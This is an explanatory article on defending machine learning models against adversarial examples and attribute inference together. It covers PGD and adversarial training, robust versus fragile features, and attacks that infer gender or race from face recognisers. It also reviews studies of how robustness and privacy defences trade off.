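# Defending machine learning models against adversarial examples and attribute inference together

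## The two attacks and what each attacker sees

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Attribute inference means working out a private fact about a person, such as gender or race, from what a model produces or shares. Researchers have mostly studied defences against these attacks separately, and few studies have attempted a joint defence, meant to resist both at once.

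In face recognition, for example, a network f, called the encoder, turns each photograph x into a vector z = f(x), called the representation, which might be 512 numbers long. The owner shares the representations so that other people can build classifiers on them without training a large network. A woman whose photograph is processed this way wants correct answers even when someone has tampered with the photograph, and she does not want anyone who holds z to learn her gender from it. Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) try to meet both demands in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*. They assume an attacker who attempts both attacks and receives the shared representations but has no access to the encoder.

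Representations can reveal gender even when nobody trained the network to recognise it. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) took representations from a network trained with ArcFace, a method for telling people apart by identity. They trained a small neural network to predict gender from labelled representations from one photo collection, then tested it on different people from another. It reached 95.8% balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on women and on men), where guessing gives 50%. A linear classifier reached only 65.1%, so a defender who had tested with that alone would have badly underestimated the leak.

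### Altering the input

The tampering attacker needs a limit, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the photograph for a different one. The perturbation budget ε sets it: the largest change the attacker may make to an input, in a stated norm. The permitted inputs form a ball around the original:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

Much of the work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which papers write as 8/255. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels.

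Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search this ball for a damaging input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both their attack and their defence on it. PGD needs a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as a model with weights θ does worse on input x with true label y. It then climbs that loss:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original photograph.
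2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, its sign gives the direction of change that would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, however steep or shallow the gradient.
4. Project: wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, put it back at the edge of the permitted range.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

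In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) )

For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and seven rounds. A pixel with original value 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If it starts at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

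PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of a few test images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that an isolated, much worse point could exist. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, is therefore an optimistic figure that a better attack can only lower.

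Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. The trainer solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the most damaging change δ. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of photographs against the current weights, replaces the photographs with the altered versions while keeping the correct labels, and then takes an ordinary training step. Danskin's theorem shows that this lowers the outer loss when the loss is smooth and the inner search is exact. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, so the case for the procedure relies partly on the observation that the loss falls steadily.

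Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. With a large budget, networks trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples lowered a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly) to 87.3%, from 95.2% under ordinary training. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 rounds of PGD. These results are from 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. At the same budget, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

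Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant called TRADES. It replaces the loss on the altered input with the loss on the unaltered input plus a penalty, weighted by 1/λ, on the largest gap between the model's predictions on x and on any x′ in the ball. The method derives from the identity that robust error equals ordinary error plus boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The weight sets the balance between these two terms. On CIFAR-10, increasing 1/λ from 1 to 6 raised robust accuracy under 20-round PGD from 49.1% to 56.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.

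PGD requires gradients, so the attacker must have the model's weights. An attacker without them can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the altered inputs also fool the real model. Seven-round PGD on the 2017 network left robust accuracy at 50.0% when the attack used the real weights and 64.2% when it used an independently trained copy. Hiding the weights therefore helps, but the attack still lowers accuracy substantially. The attacker in the face case receives z but not f, and so is in this weaker position.

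### Inferring the attribute

Papers use the term "attribute inference" for at least four situations, which differ in what the attacker has and whose attribute they are trying to infer. A defence built for one may give no protection in another.

**From a shared representation.** For the face case, *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) describes an attacker who sees a person's representation z but never the photograph. The attacker also has other photographs with known attributes and can run them through the encoder. The attacker uses the results to train a classifier that predicts the private attribute u from a representation, then applies it to the target's z. Using the last layers of a gender classifier for faces, this attack identified race correctly 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost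 uncorrelated in the data, so the gender task itself does not explain the leak. The attack was still about 61 to 62% accurate when the gender classifier had been trained on faces of a single race.

The size of the leak depends heavily on the training, though. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, He and Zhang (2021) ran a similar attack on the same face collection with a larger network and got 42.2% from a gender classifier, no better than the 42.1% baseline. Differences in the network, image size or training of the attacker could explain why the two experiments disagree. When He and Zhang switched to contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to represent two distorted views of the same photograph similarly, the attack reached 70.1%. They assume the attacker already has representations with known attributes. An attacker without access to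 the encoder, as in the face case, would have to obtain these another way.

**From an output on a person's input.** The attacker sees only the model's prediction for that person. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts mortgage eligibility. Someone who sees an applicant's score may be able to infer the applicant's race, even if race was never an input. The attacker can query the model and has records of other people whose race is known, and again trains a classifier, this time to predict race from scores. The attack works better the more the distribution of scores differs between the two groups. A score contains far less information than the representation z, so an attribute that is easy to infer from z may be hard to infer from the score.

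**About a class the model was trained on.** A face recogniser has one class for each person it can recognise. An attacker might want to know the gender of the person behind class 217 without having a photograph of them. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023) exploits the tendency of image classifiers to give a class higher scores on inputs that share the private attribute with that class's training photographs. The attacker uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make male and female versions of unrelated faces, submits them, and compares their scores for class 217. If the female versions score higher, the attacker infers that the person is a woman. The attack requires only query access to the scores and a supply of unrelated faces. Cleaning up z before sharing it would not stop this attack, because the attacker never sees a representation.

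The oldest version of attribute inference fills in a missing field of a record. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces it to a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Someone who knew a patient's recommended dose and background details could use the model to infer the patient's genetic markers. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) defines the attack formally. The attacker knows every field of a training record except one, usually knows the record's true label as well, and queries the model with each candidate value for the missing field.

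Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, describe one such attack in detail. If a census record is missing marital status, the attacker submits it to the model once as married and once as single. If the model predicts the correct label for only one version, the attacker picks that version. If both predictions are correct, the attacker picks the version with the higher confidence, and if both are wrong, the one with the lower confidence. The attacker may succeed with little help from the model, since many missing values can be guessed from the other fields alone.

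### Two attacks that look similar

In membership inference, the attacker has a complete record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. In attribute inference from a representation or an output, the target may never have been in the training set. He and Zhang have good evidence that the two risks can move in opposite directions. Switching from supervised to contrastive learning cut membership inference accuracy from 81.0% to 62.0% in one comparison and raised attribute inference accuracy from 42.2% to 70.1% in another. They argue that membership leaks through overfitting, which contrastive learning reduces, whereas attributes leak because the representation is rich in information. Results about membership inference, or about differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training record, are therefore weak evidence about attribute inference.

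Model inversion reconstructs recognisable training inputs, such as a face, from a trained model. Papers differ on whether attribute inference is a type of model inversion. Kabir and colleagues count it as one, and their marital-status attack is called "confidence score-based model inversion". *Robust Privacy* uses the terms more clearly, separating them because attribute inference recovers only some of a person's attributes. The attacks still overlap in effect, because anyone who reconstructs a recognisable face can usually tell the person's gender from it. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, also distinguish distribution inference, which targets properties of the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women, rather than any individual.

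### Measuring the leak

Plain accuracy misleads when one value of the attribute is common. In one face dataset that Aalmoes and colleagues used, 96% of the people are white, so an attacker who always answers "white" is 96% accurate and has learned nothing. Advantage avoids this. For an attribute with values 0 and 1, it is the gap between how often the attacker answers "1" when u is 1 and how often when u is 0:

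advantage = | P(answer 1 | u = 1) − P(answer 1 | u = 0) |

Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues take the maximum of this gap over all possible attackers. The maximum is zero if no attacker can do better than guessing, and one if some attacker can infer the attribute every time.

Balanced accuracy carries the same information on a different scale. Take 1,000 invented people, 900 of them with u = 1:

| | Attacker answers "1" | Attacker answers "0" | Total |
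|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| u = 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The attacker is right 870 times, for a plain accuracy of 87%. Always answering "1" would score 90%, so this looks like failure. But the attacker answers "1" for 90% of the people with u = 1 and for only 40% of those with u = 0, an advantage of 0.5. Balanced accuracy averages the hit rates in the two rows, 90% and 60%, which gives 75%. The link holds for any such table. Write p for the rate of "1" answers when u = 1 and q for the rate when u = 0. The hit rates are p and 1 − q, so

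balanced accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2 = (1 + advantage) / 2

as long as p is at least q. An attacker with p below q can simply swap the answers. The 95.8% for gender from face representations thus corresponds to an advantage of about 0.92.

When a model releases only a yes or a no, the attacker's best strategy is to guess one group for "yes" and the other for "no". The attacker's advantage therefore equals the difference between the groups' approval rates. Fairness researchers measure this difference under the name demographic parity.

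Many defences aim at mutual information instead, which does not depend on choosing an attacker. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about u before anyone has seen anything:

H(u) = − Σ P(u) log P(u)

Conditional entropy, H(u | z), is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing z. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(u; z) = H(u) − H(u | z)

Mutual information is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. It is zero exactly when z and u are independent. In the table above, H(u) is 0.325 nats, and knowing the attacker's answer reduces it to 0.262, a gain of about 0.06 nats. The attacker computed that answer from z, so z must contain at least that much information about u. If each row had 500 people, the same hit rates would give a gain of about 0.15 nats, and the advantage would still be 0.5. Unlike advantage, mutual information therefore depends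 on how common the attribute is.

Nobody can compute the mutual information I(u; z) exactly for a real face encoder, because the distribution of z is unknown. Öztürk and colleagues prove that it is at least H(u) minus an attacker's average log loss, which penalizes putting low probability on the true value. An attacker who beats chance on new people therefore shows that the representation contains information about the attribute, but an attacker may fail only because it is too weak, as the linear classifier nearly did at 65.1%.

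## How robust training can expose a private attribute

Adversarial training changes which patterns a network relies on, so it may also change what the network reveals about people. This concern dates back to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), in which Song, Shokri and Mittal ran membership inference attacks on models trained with six defences against adversarial examples. All six defences left models more vulnerable to these attacks than ordinary training did. The amount of leakage was related to the perturbation budget, the network's capacity and how well its robustness generalised to new inputs.

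That result concerns membership inference. Duddu and colleagues explain it by memorisation, since adversarial training fits the decision boundary to altered copies of the training records and so makes some individual records affect the outputs more. This explanation gives no reason to expect the model to leak more about the gender of someone who was never in the training set. The argument that adversarial training exposes attributes is instead about the kind of pattern that survives the training.

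### Robust and fragile features

A robust feature is a pattern that helps to predict the label and that no change within the perturbation budget can reverse. A fragile feature (papers say "non-robust") also helps to predict the label, but a change within the budget can reverse it. The distinction comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They count as a feature any function φ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry an animal looks could be one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature's usefulness is its average agreement with the label:

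usefulness = E [ y · φ(x) ]

Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has altered every input to make the agreement as poor as possible:

robust usefulness = E [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · φ(x + δ) ]

A robust feature's usefulness and robust usefulness are both positive. A fragile feature has clearly positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness, so under attack it points to the wrong label on average.

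Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and fragile features. With the simplest loss function that Ilyas and colleagues consider, any useful feature lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training alters the inputs so that fragile features raise the loss, so training reduces their weight.

To test whether fragile features predict anything, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of the CIFAR-10 training set in which only fragile features could help a network learn the labels. For each photograph, they chose a class at random, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture of a frog might be labelled "ship", and a person looking through the set would think that nearly all of it was mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on this set did well on unaltered test photographs. Only the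 small alterations linked the pictures to their labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also appear in real photographs of the labelled class.

Ilyas and colleagues built a second training set that kept the robust features instead. They started from an adversarially trained network. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph, adjusted its pixels until the network's last-layer representation of it matched that of the original, and gave it the original's label. Any feature that the network did not use now came from the unrelated photograph, and so had no connection with the label on average. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good clean accuracy and a fair amount of robustness. When they used an ordinary network to build the set, the network trained on it had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

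Later work has found gaps in this account. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the second experiment and got 2.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust training set still contained fragile features. They also found adversarial examples that exploit no feature of the data. To detect these, they attacked one network and checked whether four others, trained identically from different random starting points, changed their predictions too. At small budgets, many successful attacks barely affected the other four, which suggests that they exploited a quirk of the attacked network's weights. At larger budgets, most attacks worked through fragile features. Adversarial training protected against both kinds of attack, and an attacker needed a budget of about 32/255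 to manipulate the features that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network used.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that fragile features are useful in their own right, arguing that a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone if they were as good as natural features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many fragile features are small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This matters for private attributes because, if a face shows gender through both large and small cues, adversarial training may remove the small cues and make the model rely more on the large ones, and the model will still encode gender.

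### An example with two features

A small invented example shows how robustness and privacy can conflict, and when they do not. Each person has a label y, which the classifier should predict, and a private attribute u. Both are +1 or −1, each value is equally common, and y and u agree for 80% of people. The input consists of two numbers:

x₁ = u  and  x₂ = 0.1y

The attacker may change each number by up to 0.2.

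A classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ is always right on unaltered inputs. But an attacker can flip its output for everyone, for example by lowering x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1 when y is +1, so its robust accuracy is 0%. Someone who sees only the outputs learns y, and will be right about u 80% of the time by guessing that it equals y.

A classifier that outputs the sign of x₁ always outputs u, which is the correct label for 80% of people. The attacker can move x₁ from 1 to 0.8, but that does not change its sign, so robust accuracy is also 80%. But the output is now the private attribute itself, so anyone who sees it learns u with certainty, and the attacker's advantage rises from 0.6 to 1.

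By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.6 and a robust usefulness of 0.4. When rescaled to variance 1, x₂ has a usefulness of 1 and a robust usefulness of −1. Ordinary training therefore favours x₂, while adversarial training favours x₁.

No classifier can avoid this conflict. Two people with u = +1 but different labels, y = +1 and y = −1, have inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). These inputs are exactly 0.2 apart, so the attacker can turn either one into the other. A classifier that classifies one of these people correctly under every attack must therefore misclassify the other. The highest possible robust accuracy is 80%, the share of people whose label equals their attribute, and a classifier can reach it only by predicting u for everyone, which reveals u completely. The defender could hide u by always predicting +1, but would then be right only half the time.

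Now swap the roles, so that x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1u. The table shows both versions.

| Input | Feature used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | u guessed from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = u, x₂ = 0.1y | x₂ | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| x₁ = u, x₂ = 0.1y | x₁ | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| x₁ = y, x₂ = 0.1u | x₁ | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| x₁ = y, x₂ = 0.1u | x₂ | 80% | 0% | 100% |

After the swap, the feature that reveals u is the fragile one, so adversarial training drops it. Ordinary training might well keep it, because it agrees with the label for 80% of people. Suppose an ordinary network releases the score x₁ + x₂ rather than a plain yes or no. The score can be 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 or −1.1, and each value corresponds to just one combination of y and u, so an observer can always infer u. Adversarial training removes x₂ from the score, which reduces the observer's accuracy to 80%. No perfectly accurate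 classifier could reduce it further, because anyone who knows y can guess u with 80% accuracy.

Scores complicate the original version too, because an ordinary network that mixed even a little of x₁ into its score would already reveal u through that score, and adversarial training could not make the leak worse. The effect of robust training on privacy therefore depends on whether robust or fragile features carry the attribute and on how much the ordinary network already leaked.

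### Gender in face recognition

In photographs of faces, gender looks like a robust feature, because changing it means changing the hair or the shape of the face, which takes far more than shifting each pixel's brightness by a few steps. In *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, Struppek and colleagues tested whether robust face recognisers leak gender more as a result. Their attack edits photographs of other people's faces and compares the scores that the model gives the target person's class on the edited versions.

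Struppek and colleagues made each set of versions by editing a public photograph with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. One technique finds an internal code that Stable Diffusion can use to reproduce the photograph, and another changes the text while keeping the rest of the picture the same. Adding "female appearance" or "male appearance" to the description "A photo of a person" gives two versions of the same face. Hair colour and racial appearance have four versions each. The editing sometimes fails, so a separate classifier checks every version, and the attacker discards the whole set unless every version clearly shows the intended value.

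In each set, the attacker gives the highest-scoring version a credit equal to its lead over the runner-up and gives the others zero. In the paper's illustration, the brown-haired version of a face scores 1.24 and the black-haired version 1.07, so brown gets 0.17. The attacker adds up these credits for each attribute value over many faces and guesses the value with the largest total. Summing over many faces dilutes the side effects of edits, such as grey hair, which can also make a face look older. Between 10 and 25 sets were enough for reliable guesses, and inferring gender for 500 people took about two seconds.

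Struppek and colleagues first attacked ordinary face recognisers of five designs, trained on CelebA, a collection of labelled face photographs. The recognisers were trained only to identify people, from about 30 photographs of each, without attribute labels. With a ResNet-101 network, the attack inferred gender and eyeglasses correctly for about 94% of people, where guessing gives 50%. It inferred racial appearance correctly for 84% and hair colour for about 82%, where guessing gives 25%. Blond hair was the hardest value to infer, at 71%, and the attack often misclassified it as grey.

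For the comparison with robust models they switched to FaceScrub, which has 530 people, half of them women, and about 70 photographs of each. CelebA had too few photographs per person for stable adversarial training. They trained with seven-step PGD at a budget of 4/255 and then attacked gender only. On photographs cropped to the face, the results for ResNet-101 were:

| Training | People identified correctly | Gender inferred correctly |
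|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 93.1% |
| Adversarial | 88.1% | 96.6% |

The attacker was already about 93% accurate, so an increase of 3.5 points roughly halved its errors, from about 37 of the 530 people to 18. Its advantage rose from 0.86 to 0.93. Leakage also grew even though adversarial training made the recogniser less accurate. On uncropped photographs, correct identification fell from 78.8% to 55.2%, and the robust models again leaked more.

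Struppek and colleagues explain the result by extending the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues. They separate the input features that predict a person's identity from those that do not, then divide the predictive ones into robust and fragile. Adversarial training makes the model rely mainly on the robust ones. Gender is predictive because getting it right rules out half of the 530 candidates. They argue that it is also robust because people can see it easily and small pixel changes are unlikely to alter it. A robust recogniser's score for a person should therefore depend more on whether the photograph shows the right gender, and the attack measures this dependence.

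Their explanation, which they call formal, defines the kinds of feature and then assumes that gender is a robust one. It is not a theorem, and it does not derive how much the leak should grow. To support it, they used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a model's score. On 100 photographs, they calculated the share contributed by the eyes, hair, mouth, skin and other regions. Distinct features such as eyes and hair contributed more in robust models, while general areas of skin contributed more in ordinary models. This fits the explanation only loosely, because the method shows which pixels matter but not which property of them matters. Eyes and hair help to distinguish one woman from another as well as a woman from a man.

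Another explanation would fit the same results. Editing a photograph probably leaves small traces in the pixels besides the intended change, and these may shift an ordinary network's scores more than a robust network's. The same attack would then infer gender more accurately from the robust network, even if both networks relied on gender equally. Another result in the paper gives some support to this explanation. Struppek and colleagues also tried a model inversion attack that uses the network's weights, and it identified gender perfectly on ordinary CelebA recognisers. An attacker with the weights could therefore already get all the information from an ordinary network. Adversarial training may let an attacker who can only submit photographs get more of it. The people concerned are worse off under either explanation, but the remedy might differ.

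### Race and sex in a model's outputs

Duddu and colleagues surveyed how defences against one risk affect other risks, and listed the effect of adversarial training on attribute inference as unexplored. They define attribute inference as recovering an attribute of an input, whereas Struppek and colleagues infer an attribute of a class. The survey does offer a prediction, by looking for factors that both the defence and the attack depend on, and it finds two:

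- **Rare classes.** Adversarial training works less well when the data have many classes with few records, and attribute inference works better.
- **Stable patterns.** Adversarial training pushes a network towards patterns that go on predicting the label when the data change, and networks that prefer such patterns have leaked attributes less.

Based on these two factors, adversarial training should reduce the leak. But Duddu and colleagues expect the difference in outputs between groups, such as women and men, to determine the outcome. They leave open whether adversarial training widens or narrows that difference.

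The argument that learning stable patterns reduces the leak conflicts with the view of Struppek and colleagues, who expect robust features to make it worse. The survey also contains evidence for their view, though from a different attack, distribution inference. Adversarial training makes that attack easier because the network learns stable patterns that match the property the attacker wants, such as the proportion of women in the training data. The two-feature example shows how both arguments can be true, since a preference for stable patterns exposes an attribute if it is among those patterns and protects it otherwise.

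Two of the survey's three authors later helped measure the effect in *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which presents a software library for testing how defences affect risks they were not built for. One experiment uses the attack from Aalmoes and colleagues to infer race or sex from a model's outputs. It was run on CENSUS, a set of demographic records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and LFW, a set of face photographs. The attacker had half of the training data. The table gives the attacker's balanced accuracy and the robust accuracy of an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one at each budget. For comparison, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

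| Data | Budget | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, adversarially trained | Race inferred | Sex inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENSUS | no defence | – | – | 58.6% | 65.1% |
| CENSUS | 0.01 | 73.9% | 81.2% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| CENSUS | 0.03 | 44.3% | 80.1% | 60.2% | 66.2% |
| CENSUS | 0.06 | 22.7% | 80.0% | 60.3% | 66.8% |
| CENSUS | 0.1 | 20.9% | 76.0% | 60.6% | 67.4% |
| LFW | no defence | – | – | 66.8% | 76.6% |
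| LFW | 0.01 | 54.3% | 75.1% | 68.4% | 76.2% |
| LFW | 0.03 | 18.7% | 50.2% | 68.6% | 75.2% |
| LFW | 0.06 | 17.2% | 33.3% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| LFW | 0.1 | 17.2% | 19.3% | 67.8% | 75.8% |

On CENSUS the defence clearly worked, and the leak grew slightly at every step, by a total of 2.0 points for race and 2.4 for sex. Waheed and colleagues treat changes of less than 5 points as normal variation between runs, and call the effect negligible. Based on their standard errors, the rise is a little under twice the uncertainty of the difference for race and about one and a half times for sex, which is only weak evidence of an effect. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82.0% to 83.7%. If income differs between the groups, a better predictor of income will tend to separate them more, so some of the extra leak may come from better predictions rather than from robust features.

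The LFW results are largely inconclusive. Inference of race climbed to 72.4% at a budget of 0.06 and fell back to 67.8% at 0.1, but the standard errors run from about 3 to more than 6 points, so even the peak is within the noise. Inference of sex fell slightly. Most of the adversarially trained models were also barely robust, so they cannot show how robustness affects privacy. At a budget of 0.1, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 17.2% to only 19.3%. It worked reasonably well only at 0.01, where inference of race rose by 1.6 points with a standard error of 6.4 and inference of sex fell by 0.4. Waheed and colleagues conclude that they cannot say whether adversarial training affects attribute inference.

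### Why the results differ

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The 3.5-point rise on FaceScrub would also count as normal variation under the 5-point rule that Waheed and colleagues use. It is stronger evidence than its size suggests because a rise of 3.5 points from 93% halves the attacker's errors, and because the uncropped photographs gave the same pattern. But both of these comparisons involve one attribute and one collection of faces.

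The attacker also gets more information from a face recogniser than from an income model. A face recogniser gives a separate score for each of 530 people, and gender is directly useful for telling those people apart. The attacker can also choose the photographs and test as many faces as needed. An income model gives only one answer per person, which reveals less about sex or race. This may be why the attack on CENSUS starts at 59% to 65% while the attack on faces starts at 93%.

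The attribute also reaches the output differently in photographs and census records. Gender is visible in a photograph, and a perturbation budget of 4/255 does not hide it. Amulet leaves the private attribute out of the input, so in a census record it can reach the output only through other fields, such as marital status, and those fields may not be robust. Adversarial training could strengthen some of these links and weaken others, which would leave a small net change like the one on CENSUS.

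The leak may also depend on whether a person's data was used in training. Struppek and colleagues infer attributes of people whose photographs the recogniser was trained on. If adversarial training makes a network memorise its training records more closely, as work on membership inference suggests, that memorisation could add to the leak about those people but not about anyone else. Nobody has separated this effect from that of robust features.

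Neither study measures the leak from a shared representation. An ordinary encoder's representation may already leak nearly everything, as the 95.8% for gender from ArcFace representations suggests, which would leave adversarial training little to expose. Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured this leak for an encoder trained only for robustness, as a comparison for their joint defence. To separate the other explanations, someone would have to run both kinds of attack on the same face models, at several budgets that the models can withstand, and compare people inside the training set with people outside it.

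## How privacy defences can weaken robustness

The direct evidence that privacy defences weaken robustness comes from work on model inversion, which reconstructs training images. Applying this evidence to attribute inference is an extrapolation, because the two attacks depend on different things from a model.

Researchers first saw this link in reverse, when a defence against adversarial examples weakened privacy. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) ran three inversion attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. Such attacks on an ordinary network tend to produce adversarial examples, images that strongly activate a class but don't look like anything recognisable. The attacks became feasible when the network was adversarially trained. If they work because adversarial training removes fragile features, adding such features might prevent inversion, but would also make the model easier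 to fool.

### What inversion defences change

Newer attacks avoid meaningless images by searching only among pictures that an image generator can draw. The Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) works like this:

1. Take a generator trained on public photographs of other people. It turns a vector of numbers into a face.
2. Feed the face to the target model and compute a loss that is low when the model is confident that it shows, say, person 217.
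3. Use the model's gradients to adjust the vector, and repeat for about 50 rounds.
4. Keep the best faces.

The attacker needs the model's weights. To score the attack, researchers train a separate classifier on the same people and measure leakage as the share of reconstructions it assigns to the right person.

Several defences aim to make the model's internal representations depend less on the training images. MID penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the representations and the images. BiDO penalises another measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). TL-DMI starts from a network trained on public images and freezes its early layers, which leaves fewer weights to train on the private images.

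Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested whether these defences work for the reason given. HSIC measures how strongly features of the input x vary together with features of the representation z:

HSIC(x, z) = ‖ E[φ(x)ψ(z)ᵀ] − E[φ(x)] E[ψ(z)]ᵀ ‖²

Here φ and ψ are fixed nonlinear transformations, and HSIC is zero when the variables are independent. The table gives results for a ResNet-152 network trained to recognise the 530 people in FaceScrub, with HSIC measured after each of the network's four main blocks.

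| Defence | Clean accuracy | Leakage | HSIC, blocks 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 71.5, 72.6, 72.8, 62.0 |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |
| BiDO, retuned | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |

TL-DMI cut leakage the most and left HSIC almost unchanged. BiDO was designed to lower HSIC but slightly raised it. When Torp and colleagues retuned BiDO so that HSIC fell, the model leaked slightly more than under the standard settings. This shows that lowering HSIC in the earlier layers does not help. However, HSIC stayed at 71.8 in the last block, which the final classification depends on, so the effect of lowering it there remains untested.

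Two other experiments separate leakage from memorisation. In the first, Torp and colleagues shuffled the names on the training photographs, so the network could only learn them by rote. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set, yet the attack's reconstructions looked much less like the training faces than usual, partly because each shuffled class mixed different people and had no single face to reconstruct. In the second, they blanked out the same 97.8% of pixels in every photograph before training. Leakage was still 59.2%, against 63.4% for an undefended model of similar accuracy. They suggest that the generator, which already encodes what faces look like, filled in the missing detail.

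### Robust accuracy as a predictor of leakage

Torp and colleagues propose that the defences work by making the model rely on fragile features instead of robust ones. The model can still identify a person from fragile features, but a reconstruction built from them does not look like anyone. If so, a model that leaks less private information should be easier to fool with adversarial examples.

They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Almost every model scored zero at the usual budget of 8/255, so they used budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. All three are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which is about 0.004, so the results show how sensitive a model is rather than how it would perform under realistic attacks. On the network in the table, TL-DMI reduced robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0005 from 89.9% to zero, while clean accuracy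 fell by less than five points.

They then fitted a regression to 18 models, covering the undefended network and the three defences on two face collections and two network designs. With m for the expected leakage and R(ε) for robust accuracy at budget ε, it is

log( m / (1 − m) ) = β₀ + β₁ · clean accuracy + β₂ · R(0.0025) + β₃ · R(0.0005) + β₄ · R(0.00001)

The fit was very close, with a pseudo-R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), and a linear version reached 0.93. Adding clean accuracy to an equation that already included robust accuracy barely improved the fit. However, an equation with five coefficients can fit 18 points closely even if the relationship doesn't hold generally. With IF-GMI, a stronger attack that also adjusts the generator's inner layers, the two pseudo-R² values fell to 0.84 and 0.63.

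Torp and colleagues also convert the coefficients into a cost of privacy. One percentage point less leakage goes with a loss of robust accuracy of 0.31 points at a budget of 0.0025, 5.4 points at 0.0005 and 0.91 points at 0.00001. These numbers are easy to misread. Each is the reciprocal of a slope:

cost = 1 / ( β · m̄(1 − m̄) ), where m̄ is the average leakage

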